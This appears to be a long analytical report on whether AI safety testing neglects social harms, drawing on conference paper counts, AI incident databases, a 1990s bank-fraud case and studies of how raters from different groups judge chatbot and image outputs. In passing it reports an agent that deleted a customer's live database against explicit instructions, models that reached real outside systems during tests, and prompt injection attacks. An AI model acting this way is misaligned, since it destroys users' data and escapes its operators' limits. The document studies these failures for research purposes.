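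Silva and Oduro recognise the problem and add checks that depend less on how they sorted the papers. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others examined safety measures and found, for instance, that toxicity filters and similar interventions harmed speakers of African American English, but still presented this as an ethics problem. The three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of those on race. This is good evidence that researchers classify racial harm as something other than safety, but it doesn't show whether AI companies test for it.

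Safety papers rarely dealt with specific catastrophes either. About 72% were on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red teaming or alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about dangerous capabilities, biological risk, deception by AI systems or methods for controlling them. The count excludes workshops, preprints and company reports, so it is weak evidence of how often companies test for these dangers. In conference papers, however, research on catastrophes has not displaced research on social harms.

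The two fields also differ in the evidence they use:

| Evidence or method | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About a tenth of ethics papers study people, roughly ten times the share of safety papers that do, but more than two-thirds of ethics papers use automated metrics. About two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the machine-learning and language-processing conferences, as did nearly all the safety papers. Over the six years, these conferences accepted roughly 2,800 ethics papers and 2,100 safety papers. Mainstream computing conferences clearly publish research on social harms, though the number of safety papers has recently grown much faster.

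### Should "AI safety" include social harms?

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that specify which dangerous abilities in a model would trigger extra safeguards. Silva and Oduro note that these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. Most contain no trigger for discrimination. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions, Nvidia's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

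Supporters of a narrow definition point to the size of the stakes. Asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called the possible replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. There is also a practical argument that preventing a biological attack and preventing biased lending require different knowledge, so a term that covers both may not help a company decide whom to hire or when to stop a release.

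Silva and Oduro reply that the narrow definition contains a judgement about whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as the model of humanity and everyone else as a deviation from it. On this view, racism has been catastrophic for Black people for centuries, and a field that claims to protect humanity while leaving racism to others has defined humanity too narrowly. They conclude that the difference between "catastrophe" and "bias" is who is harmed rather than how severely.

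Their counts don't establish that conclusion. An engineered pandemic would kill people of every race, so researchers could focus on preventing one without valuing some lives above others. But Tegmark's argument doesn't justify leaving social harms untested. It supports spending more to reduce extinction risks if they are likely enough and the spending works. A company can do that and still pay someone to check appeal deadlines, which costs very little by comparison.

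Much of the practical disagreement is about whether the narrow field takes resources from the broad one. If a separate team tests for discrimination and can delay a release, it makes little difference whether anyone calls its work safety. At the ten conferences, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, so the growth of safety research did not shrink ethics research. Companies may be different because they give safety frameworks special authority, and harms outside those frameworks lack that protection when budgets fall.

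### AI safety as a culture of its own

The culture of the AI safety community, rather than that of engineers, may shape which harms get tested for. Silva and Oduro cite a study by Ahmed and colleagues that describes AI safety as a community with its own methods, overlapping sources of funding and a shared commitment to preventing long-term and catastrophic harm. Silva and Oduro add that the community developed mainly outside universities and has its own vocabulary. If that is right, people can adopt its priorities without studying engineering, and most engineers may never encounter them.

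The two cultures should produce different tests. Engineering's technical/social split would lead a team to test for security holes and neglect wrong deadlines. It gives no particular reason to test whether a model seeks power, which seems far from anything on a computing syllabus. Yet OpenAI made power-seeking a priority for GPT-4. Most AI researchers don't seem to share that priority, judging by how few named existential risk in O'Donovan's survey. The influence of a smaller community explains OpenAI's choice better than engineering education does.

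The timing also suggests that the safety community had more influence than engineering education. Safety papers rose from 1.5% of the total in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024, and engineering education did not change that quickly. However, ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the money and political attention that followed could have produced the same rise by giving researchers with no ties to the safety community a reason to join the field.

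The culture of computing as a whole explains testing methods better than the culture of the safety community does, because researchers in both safety and ethics prefer automated metrics to studies of people. Neither culture explains why developers report most consistently on sensitive content. Reputation and ease of measurement are more obvious causes of that.

### Do the members of a team determine what it tests?

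GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 seem to support the weak form of the claim, since OpenAI wanted different expertise for each and tested them for different harms. But according to OpenAI's summary, its own staff set the first priorities, which then guide the choice of outside red teamers. If a company decides to test for biological weapons and recruits biologists to do it, its records will link biologists with biology tests even if the biologists had no say in what to test. The AI Democracy Projects similarly brought in election officials because the subject was elections.

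Outside pressures can also change a team and its tests at the same time. A new privacy law or a newspaper scandal might lead a company to hire privacy lawyers and run privacy tests in the same month. One interviewee in Reuel's study said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". A researcher who saw only the staff list and the test results might credit the lawyers with a change that would have happened without them.

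The large counts can't be used to calculate the correlation either. Reuel and colleagues recorded the country and type of organisation behind each model but not what the evaluators had studied. The other two counts classify measures and papers, not the people who wrote them. Outside evaluators may publish more on bias because they trained differently from a developer's staff, or because they have no product to protect.

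Failures that testers found without being told to look for them are more revealing. Ahmad and colleagues say that outside red teamers can broaden the company's first list of areas to test. For example, red teamers working on GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering. A company could make such cases more useful by publishing its original list, the harms that red teamers added, and those red teamers' professional backgrounds.

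## Incident databases and the categories they use

Three incident databases could provide an outside check on companies' tests: the AI Incident Database, a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. If a kind of harm appears often in these databases but rarely in companies' tests, the testers may be overlooking it.

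### How a case gets into a database

Journalists, researchers and ordinary users send the AI Incident Database news stories, court filings and other public documents, and volunteer editors review them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a near miss, and at least one adequate source. The AI must also have played a real part, which editors judge by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The editor then writes a short, neutral summary and attaches any later reports about the same event. The database records what public sources allege, and its editors don't independently investigate every claim.

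These rules leave out much of what a red team would find. Editors normally exclude errors that occur only in testing, security weaknesses that nobody has exploited, and wrong answers that nobody relied on. A made-up legal citation, for example, becomes an incident once a lawyer files it in court. The benefits chatbot's wrong deadline becomes an incident only when a claimant misses her appeal because of it and a public source reports this. An audit showing that the chatbot makes more mistakes in Spanish would count as an "issue" unless it identified particular cases. Atherton and McGregor warn that the database may underrepresent harms that unfold "as ordinary administration", and a missed appeal is one such harm.

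The OECD's monitor depends more on software. The monitor takes news events that involve AI from the service Event Registry, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In early 2025 the OECD was still developing a way for people to submit cases directly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the monitor groups related stories and generates labels for the harm, its severity, the people affected and the place. The monitor also covers hazards, which are events that could lead to harm but haven't yet.

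The AIAAIC repository includes both incidents and controversies, compiled by hand from public sources. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes the repository's definition of an incident, which covers only events that become public and take the form of a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis".

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database held 869 incidents in January 2025, based on 4,406 media reports. AIAAIC had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). Both databases have probably grown a good deal since, because reported incidents are becoming more frequent. Stanford University's AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower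 Imperative*.

The OECD's monitor collects far more cases than AIAAIC or the AI Incident Database. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children from all three. Of these, 1,143 came from the monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The researchers removed duplicates, which may have affected the split.

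### Sorting by cause or by harm

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that CVE, a public catalogue of software security flaws, partly inspired the AI Incident Database. A well-known outside check on engineers' tests therefore borrows from an engineering tradition. But researchers have sorted the database's incidents in several ways, and the categories they choose affect whether a failure looks technical or social.

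One of the database's schemes, called goals, methods and failures, deals with technical causes. Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor, who founded the database, devised it for annotators with technical expertise, who record what the system was supposed to do, which techniques it used and what technical failure probably led to the harm. Companies seldom publish the cause of a failure, so annotators often have to infer it from news reports.

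CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, has a classification scheme that focuses on harm but also covers the technologies and organisations involved. Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, and others then review their work, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page.

Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues published a more thoroughly human-centred taxonomy in 2024. They thought most existing taxonomies served researchers and policymakers and were hard for the general public to use. They built theirs from earlier taxonomies and documented incidents, then revised it with experts and through tests in which crowdworkers labelled cases. Their categories include physical and psychological harm, so someone who has suffered one can find it in the list without knowing how the system works.

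Unlike incident databases, the MIT AI Risk Repository lists risks that people have described, whether or not they have happened. Peter Slattery and colleagues compiled it from 43 frameworks by researchers and companies, and it held 967 risks when Rao and colleagues used it. One of its two taxonomies classifies the cause of each risk by whether a human or an AI is responsible, whether the act is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. The other sorts risks into seven subject areas, six of them adapted from a taxonomy by the AI company DeepMind. MIT also runs a tracker that applies both taxonomies to the AI Incident Database, so people can compare predicted risks with reported harms.

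A 2025 case shows how much the choice of scheme matters. An AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The table's middle column applies the goals, methods and failures scheme to the reported facts. The right-hand column gives the harm codes that Jiao and colleagues chose, using categories similar to Abercrombie's.

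| What a reader might want to know | Goals, methods and failures | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| What was the system for? | Detecting weapons | Blank |
| What technique did it use? | Image recognition | Blank |
| What went wrong technically? | It mistook a harmless object for a gun | Blank |
| What happened to the student? | Blank | Loss of rights and freedoms |
| What was the wider harm? | Blank | Erosion of due process |
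| Why did a false alarm lead to handcuffs? | Blank | Blank |

Engineers who saw only the middle column might test the detector on more snack packets. The right-hand column would give them a reason to ask what happens to a student after a false alarm. Neither column shows why the school's false alarm ended in handcuffs. Jiao and colleagues blame the severity of the case on the escalation procedure around an ordinary error, but their scheme allows only one main failure per incident. They chose the detector's unreliability, so the procedure doesn't appear in their totals. The scheme also allows only one harm to the individual, which leaves out any fear the student felt.

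For the same reason, the most common type of harm varies by source. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) gives early results from the CSET scheme, in which 24% of incidents concerned physical health and safety. More than half involved harm to social and political systems, psychology or civil liberties. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, makes the problems look much more technical. Its largest category is "lack of capability or robustness" (20%), followed by cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18%), and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (12%).

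A lack of capability is a cause of harm, so the same incident can fit a category in both lists. A crash caused by a self-driving car could count as physical harm in one and as poor robustness in the other. The collections also cover different years and sources, so the contrast may partly reflect real differences between the incidents.

### Comparing incidents with tests

A researcher can check tests against incidents by sorting both into the same categories and comparing the shares. If fraud accounts for 20% of incidents but only 5% of tests, testers are giving it a quarter of the attention it would get if tests were distributed like incidents.

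Rao and colleagues made a similar comparison, but used the risks that developers write about instead of the tests they run. They took these risks from model cards, the documents in which developers describe the models they share on Hugging Face's website. Of 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to extract risks from the rest, then removed repetitions by hand, leaving 2,863. They sorted these risks, the 967 from the MIT repository and the 869 incidents into the same categories.

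Developers wrote mainly about their models' limitations, safety problems and bias, which together accounted for more than half of the harms in the incidents. Researchers whose frameworks are in the MIT repository put more emphasis on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which accounted for less than 15%. Both groups paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, although these were common in the incidents.

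This is some evidence against the claim that engineers overlook the harms that matter. The developers' list matched the reported incidents better than the list with broader social concerns, and it included bias, which critics often say engineers neglect. Developers missed fraud, but so did the researchers, so engineering culture alone probably doesn't explain the omission. Rao and colleagues suggest that both groups find it hard to predict how people will misuse a system.

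A weakness of the comparison is that Rao and colleagues counted a risk once even if thousands of model cards mentioned it, but counted every incident separately. If developers constantly worried about bias and described it in the same few ways, bias would still take up a small share of the catalogue. Writing that a model may be biased is also much easier than testing it for bias. Reuel's review of release documents showed that developers can mention a social harm without reporting any results on it.

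Jiao and colleagues instead classified the 1,331 incidents involving children by where the failure arose. They attributed 779 to how people designed, deployed or governed a system in its setting, 297 to misuse, 196 to the model's behaviour and 59 to the handling of private data. They conclude that testing models isn't enough to anticipate the harms most often documented for children.

However, some of the 779 incidents might have been easy to find by testing a model. In one, My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to an app popular with teenagers, discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues classified this as a violation of contextual norms rather than a defect in the model, but a red teamer posing as a 13-year-old could have found it quickly. The study's coders also often disagreed about the type of failure. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale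 where 1 is perfect, which the researchers treat as good enough only for provisional conclusions.

Even a perfect count of incidents would be a poor guide to how much testing each harm deserves. A harm may be rare among incidents because companies test for it and fix what they find. A company that stopped testing for weapon instructions because the databases contained few cases could bring the danger back. Catastrophes that have never happened don't appear in the count, but some would be bad enough to justify a lot of testing. And a harm may produce many incidents only because millions of people use the system, so Atherton and McGregor advise against treating counts as safety rates without a measure of use.

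The incidents and the tests may also concern different systems. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compared a well-known list of security risks for language models with a large collection of incidents. More than a third of the labelled incidents, 2,394 in all, fell outside the list. Many of these involved facial recognition, hiring tools or recommendation systems, which the list was not meant to cover. The paper attributes the mismatch to how the collection was assembled rather than to the list.

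### Whose harms reach the record

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that nearly all the media reports in the AI Incident Database are in English, that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents the media cover, and that the media prefer surprising or controversial events. A team that used the database to correct its own blind spots could therefore pick up those of English-language journalists, and the Spanish-speaking claimant might be missing from both the team's tests and the database.

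*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path into a database as a series of filters. For instance, someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was responsible, and then disclose it. Differences in the chance of passing each filter multiply. Suppose a chatbot's insult to a celebrity has a 90% chance of passing each of these three filters, and a wrong appeal deadline has a 20% chance. The insult would get through 73% of the time and the deadline 0.8% of the time. If both happened equally often, the database would contain about 90 insults for every wrong deadline.

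News reports can reveal harms that official lists omit. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed English-language news from 27 countries and found 16 types of risk missing from a taxonomy based on government and company policies. They could have missed harms reported only in other languages.

Incident counts also depend on what interests journalists. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that the share is growing for some and shrinking for others. A theme's share can shrink because the harm has become rarer, because journalists have lost interest in it, or because another theme has grown faster.

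Individual records can be wrong, too. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reported incidents involving AI agents, systems that take actions such as deleting files or sending payments. They used AI to check each record against the most detailed source available and corrected 76 of them. In one case, a headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

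Despite these biases, if the databases contain many well-documented cases of a harm that companies never test for, there is probably a gap in the tests. But a lack of recorded cases is very weak evidence that a harm doesn't happen.

### What went wrong with cash machines

The clearest example of losses exposing a bad threat model predates all of these databases. In 1992, hundreds of British bank customers sued over money that had disappeared from their accounts, often through cash-machine withdrawals they said they hadn't made. Their side hired Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, who interviewed former bank employees and criminals and studied victims' statements. He published the results in 1993 in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*.

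The machines' security designers had prepared for attackers with the skills of a government intelligence agency, who would try to break the encryption that protected customers' PINs. Most of the real frauds were much simpler, such as bank employees stealing cards and PINs. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 staff might expect about two such thefts every working day if it issued both through its branches. One bank borrowed a contractor's laptop to create a secret key, and none of the managers present realised the laptop could record it. The contractor later used the recording to decrypt the key that protected the bank's PINs, and claimed to have done it only for fun.

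Anderson found that only two of the sophisticated attacks that most worried makers of security equipment had led to losses, and both could just as easily count as implementation mistakes.

Professional culture seems to be part of the explanation. Anderson writes that companies had brought in cryptographers from government, who apparently kept their military assumptions about secrecy. Security researchers "tended to consider such blunders uninteresting" and concentrated on subtler weaknesses. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher in Alvarado Garcia's interviews thought that rewriting prompts contributed little to technology. In both cases, a belief about what counts as skilled work drew attention away from simple but common failures.

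Anderson gives other causes. Banks and governments kept their failures secret, so designers couldn't learn from them as aircraft engineers learn from crashes. Staff who knew about a problem often kept quiet to avoid embarrassing a powerful colleague. American law required banks to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was cheating, and Anderson thinks this helped to promote better security technology. British banks could tell customers that they were lying or mistaken, which gave the banks less reason to look for faults.

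Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, uses the case to argue that AI companies need evaluators from outside their own community. Gaikwad notes that later researchers with other backgrounds found new kinds of attack on encryption, such as working out a secret key from how long a calculation takes. Gaikwad also says that Anderson traced the problem to the evaluators' mathematical training. This goes further than Anderson's paper, which puts more weight on military assumptions and on how banks were run.

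The study has limits as evidence. Anderson was working for the customers' side, withheld some details for legal reasons and gave no overall percentage for each kind of fraud. Losses from broken encryption may also have been scarce because the cryptographers had done their work well. The banks needed to test both their procedures and the mathematics.

Something similar may be happening with AI agents. Wang and colleagues examined 72 incidents with real-world harm, and 62 of them involved no attacker. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. Victims may be less willing to report a successful attack than an accident, and existing defences may already stop many attacks, so these figures probably don't show the true balance between attacks and accidents.

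Wang and colleagues also tested the causes directly, which avoids part of this problem. They rebuilt incidents offline and ran current AI models on two versions of each, one with the reported hazard and one without. In the Replit case, the hazard was that the agent's tests used the same database as the live site. Five models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. For all five, the rebuilt accidents caused more harm than rebuilt prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Defences that look for hidden instructions can't prevent these accidents because the accidents don't involve any.

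Deleting a live database is a technical failure, so the technical/social split would not lead engineers to ignore it. The 2026 cases in which models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests were also technical problems that engineers did not expect, so testers miss technical harms as well as social ones.

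## Experiments in which people from different groups rate the same outputs

The results of a safety test depend on the system, the instructions and the employer, as well as on the people who judge the outputs. To isolate the effect of the people, researchers can recruit many raters of known background, give them identical outputs and instructions, and compare their scores. Any difference between two groups' scores then can't be due to the outputs.

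These experiments concern the last stage of the argument, in which a rater decides whether an output counts as a failure. They can support the weak form of the claim but not the strong one, because researchers can't randomly assign people's backgrounds. For example, women and men who rate images online may also differ in income, work or how much online abuse they have received.

An early example is DICES, a 2023 dataset of chatbot conversations. In one part, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations, according to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Developers usually settle disagreements between raters by majority vote, which hides who disagreed. With 123 ratings of every conversation, researchers could see who was in the minority and what they objected to.

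### Google's study of AI-generated images

A Google team extended the method to images. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, a dataset for which 637 people rated 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image an AI model produced from it. The raters belonged to 30 groups of about 21 people, one for every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. The researchers had sorted the pairs by the harm they might contain, with 450 for bias, 300 for sexually explicit images and 250 for violence.

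Each rater judged about 50 pairs, and each pair received about 32 ratings from people in nearly all the groups. Raters gave two scores from 0 to 4, one for how harmful they found the image and one for how harmful they thought other people would find it. The table shows how likely one group was to give a higher score than another. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
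|---|---|---|
| Women scored higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters scored higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18 to 27 scored higher than ages 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

To see what 0.55 means, imagine two scores for images on the same topic, one from a woman and one from a man of the same age band and ethnicity. If you had to guess which score was the woman's, you could pick the higher one and toss a coin when they were equal. You would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if you ignored the scores. (This assumes that the calculation splits ties evenly, which is usual but which the paper doesn't specify.)

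If the scores followed a bell curve, 0.55 would correspond to a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations, and 0.52 to about 0.07. On the scale from 0 to 4, women averaged 1.08 for harm to themselves and men averaged 0.85. The difference between age groups was statistically significant but far too small to matter.

Small differences between individuals can still change a decision about a borderline image. Rastogi and colleagues simulated the small panels that companies often use. For each pair, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and checked whether only one panel would flag the image. They repeated this 100 times and counted the pairs on which the panels disagreed in at least half the draws.

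South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 bias pairs that the other raters marked safe, or about 5% to 6% of the 450 bias pairs. White raters showed a weaker tendency in the other direction and did not flag 17 bias pairs that the rest flagged. In each category of harm, women flagged most of the pairs that men flagged, and 9 to 14 more pairs than men in total.

Some of these cases may be due to chance. Each pair had only about six ratings from any one ethnic group, so repeated draws of five mostly reuse the same raters. If those six happen to be strict, the whole group will look strict. Running the same simulation on randomly formed groups would show how many of the 24 to 28 cases chance can explain.

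### Images chosen because people disagreed

Differences between groups also look larger on the DIVE images than they would on ordinary outputs. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public competition to find innocent-seeming prompts that lead to harmful images. The person who submitted each prompt-image pair had called it unsafe, and five policy raters had then judged it. Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to pairs on which these six people were most evenly split.

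Pairs that all six people called unsafe made up 44% of the original collection but under 6% of DIVE, while pairs with two, three or four votes for "unsafe" went from 17% to 53%. Including more disputed pairs is a sensible way to study disagreement, since everyone gives similar answers about a plainly violent image. But it means a company can't take the 5% to 6% from the simulated panels as the share of harms its own raters would miss.

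The selection matters even more when comparing DIVE's raters with policy raters. Rastogi and colleagues measured how often policy raters had passed images whose most common rating from DIVE's raters indicated harm. By this standard, policy raters missed many cases of bias and fewer explicit or violent ones. Two automated safety classifiers also missed many cases of bias. The researchers conclude that existing evaluations may miss harms that a more diverse group of raters would catch.

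However, a majority of policy raters had flagged about 53% of the original collection, compared with 24% of the pairs in DIVE. The selection removed most of the harms that policy raters had caught and kept many that they had not flagged or had disagreed about, so it was bound to make them look less sensitive. The comparison also used the higher of each DIVE rater's two scores, which made those raters more likely to be counted as finding an image harmful.

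This is still the closest DIVE comes to comparing people with different occupational training. But Rastogi and colleagues had no information about the policy raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so if policy raters miss bias, the cause could be the rules they learned or the kind of people who took the job.

### Whose scores match the written policy?

Two groups can have the same average score but mean different things by it. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) measures each group's responsiveness, or how well the group's scores reflect the severity of a harm.

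Suppose policy raters flag 20% of the images a group scores as 1, 40% of those it scores as 2 and 60% of those it scores as 3. That group's scores rise with severity as the policy defines it. If policy raters instead flag 40% of the images at every score, the company learns no more about the policy from a 3 than from a 1. The researchers also measured whether a group gives higher scores to images that policy raters flag than to images that policy raters pass.

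In DIVE, Latinx and East Asian raters' scores rose least consistently with the severity ratings given by policy raters, but these groups distinguished flagged images from passed ones about as well as other groups did. When Mishra and colleagues compared each group's scores with the judgement of the rest of the crowd instead, Black raters' scores matched least well on both measures.

The researchers suggest that the crowd's judgement may not reflect how historically marginalised groups see harm, and that the written guidelines may cover those groups' concerns better. If so, raters who follow good rules can account for a minority's concerns without belonging to it, and replacing policy raters with the average opinion of a diverse crowd could lose some of those concerns. The weak form of the claim would then cover the people who write the rules as well as those who apply them.

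### Harm to oneself and harm to others

The differences between groups shrank when raters judged harm to others. Someone who isn't offended by an image may still know that other people would be. A company could therefore reduce the influence of its raters' backgrounds by asking them about harm to others.

The drawback of asking about harm to others is that people may overestimate how much an image bothers others. White raters scored harm to others at 1.15 on average and South Asian raters at 1.36, but the average score for harm to oneself across all raters was only about 1. Raters may have been thinking of the most sensitive viewer rather than a typical one. Either way, a company that used this question would probably flag more images overall.

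Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, looked into why men and women differed in the same ratings. Women's scores for harm to themselves and harm to others were closer together than men's. To check whether images that sexualised women explained this, the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related pairs, but the difference barely changed. Removing 200 pairs about race or nationality also made little difference to the gap between White raters and the rest.

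So raters weren't simply reacting to images of their own group. This weakens one argument for matching raters to the group that a test targets, as the red-teaming method STAR does, but doesn't refute it, because women may still have appeared in many of the remaining images.

### Different values or misread instructions

Raters can also disagree because some misunderstood the task. Oesterling and colleagues tried to separate such mistakes from differences in values by working out the rules that each DICES rater seemed to follow. They used AI models to list what each conversation contained, such as a false factual claim or a chatbot changing the subject. A program then searched for combinations of these features that predicted when a given rater would answer "unsafe". The researchers compared these rules with rules derived the same way from safety experts' answers.

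Some raters misread the instructions. They were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but marked conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had refused to go along. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had marked such replies safe, but the written policy didn't clearly cover them.

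When raters disagree, a company can retrain those who misread the task and rewrite a vague rule, but if people understand the rule and still disagree, it has to decide whose judgement should count. If a study reports only average scores, readers could mistake any of these causes of disagreement for a difference in values.

Oesterling and colleagues also found rules that distinguished groups. In one conversation, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education marked this unsafe, perhaps because they saw it as medical advice, while those with a high school education or less marked it safe. This is a single example, and the researchers make no causal claims about groups. They tested their method mainly on labels from language models, where the inferred rules predicted 71% to 83% of answers. The method may describe individual human raters less accurately.

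### How little demographics predict

DIVE's raters disagreed with members of their own demographic group almost as much as with everyone else. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among all raters was 0.24. It was 0.25 among women and 0.24 between women and men. Of the groups defined by both age and ethnicity, Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with each other most, at 0.33, while their agreement with other raters was 0.24.

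Results from other datasets are similar. Some raters are consistently stricter than others, and *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) examines how much of this variation demographics explain. Age, gender and, where available, ethnicity explained an average of about 5% across eight datasets, and 9% for DIVE.

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts, many of them borderline. Demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained 27%.

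Someone who can predict a group's average answer may still be unable to predict its members' answers. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) named their paper *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* after the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. They trained models to predict how 5,002 Americans would rate the toxicity of online comments. One version was trained only on each person's ratings, another also used the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and a third replaced those groups with random groups of the same sizes.

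Models that used real demographic groups did not score significantly better than models that used random ones. For women, the models scored 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random groups, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

Demographics had little room to improve predictions in that test, because the models had already seen how each person rated other comments. Knowing that a rater is a woman adds little if you already know she is strict. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore also tested predictions for people whose ratings the model had never seen. They used five datasets, including DICES, and raters' age, gender, race and education. Adding these traits still barely improved predictions over using the text alone. For raters the model had already seen, demographics had helped mainly when someone had a unique combination of traits,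 which let the model recognise the individual.

Other information about raters may predict their answers better. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only rater characteristics that predicted toxicity scores in every split of the data were whether people were fine with seeing a particular post and whether they wanted it removed. This is nearly circular, since someone who wants a post removed will usually call it toxic.

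These results don't contradict DIVE. A group difference that barely helps predict one person's answer can still affect a large panel's average, because averaging reduces individual variation but not the difference between groups. Suppose women's scores average 0.18 standard deviations higher than men's and every rater's score is independent. One woman would give a higher score than one man 55% of the time. The average of five women would be higher than the average of five men about 61% of the time, and with 50 in each group, about 81% of the time.

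For the same reason, raters' background can affect how they judge particular outputs even when it explains little overall. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups using an international survey of values. In most of the datasets they could check, roughly 10% of items seemed unsafe to raters from only one of these groups, so a company that didn't recruit raters from that group could judge those items safe. But the evidence for each item can be weak. Under the researchers' formula, an item can qualify if two of three raters from one group call it unsafe and none of three from another does. Under a stricter cut-off, the share fell to about 3%.

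In two studies, language models did poorly at imitating raters from different groups, which a company might try as a way to get different perspectives. Rastogi and colleagues found that giving a small model a rater's demographics improved its match with human scores, but the correlation was still only about 0.23. Saakyan and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably reproduce different groups' judgements, although they could help pick out items that people should check. Both teams used fairly small models, and larger ones may do better.

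### Ordinary raters also put tangible dangers first

Critics say that engineers notice direct dangers more readily than social harms. The raters in *PluriHarms*, who were recruited through a website for paid research participants rather than from AI companies, showed a similar tendency. Li and colleagues found that prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime received higher harm scores, while psychological and social harm were associated with lower scores. Prompts about basic rights or fairness also received higher scores, so the raters didn't ignore social questions altogether.

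If the public also gives more weight to immediate physical danger, engineering culture isn't needed to explain why a company's testers do. Engineering culture could still strengthen the testers' tendency, but showing this would require engineers to rate the same prompts. Li and colleagues measured how familiar people were with AI, but they combined the answers with measures of empathy, imagination and moral concern, so the effect of technical knowledge alone is unknown.

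### The missing comparison between professions

None of these studies compared engineers with domain experts or lay raters. Of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined, five recorded raters' education levels and two recorded something about their employment. DIVE excluded people without at least a technical or community college education, and all its raters lived in the United States or Britain. It can be used to show that women and men judge images differently, but not to compare programmers with social workers.

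Studies of a single profession suggest that occupational training may not produce shared judgements. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. Although the psychiatrists had similar training and the same instructions, their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers often treat 0.40 as the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes could be most dangerous.

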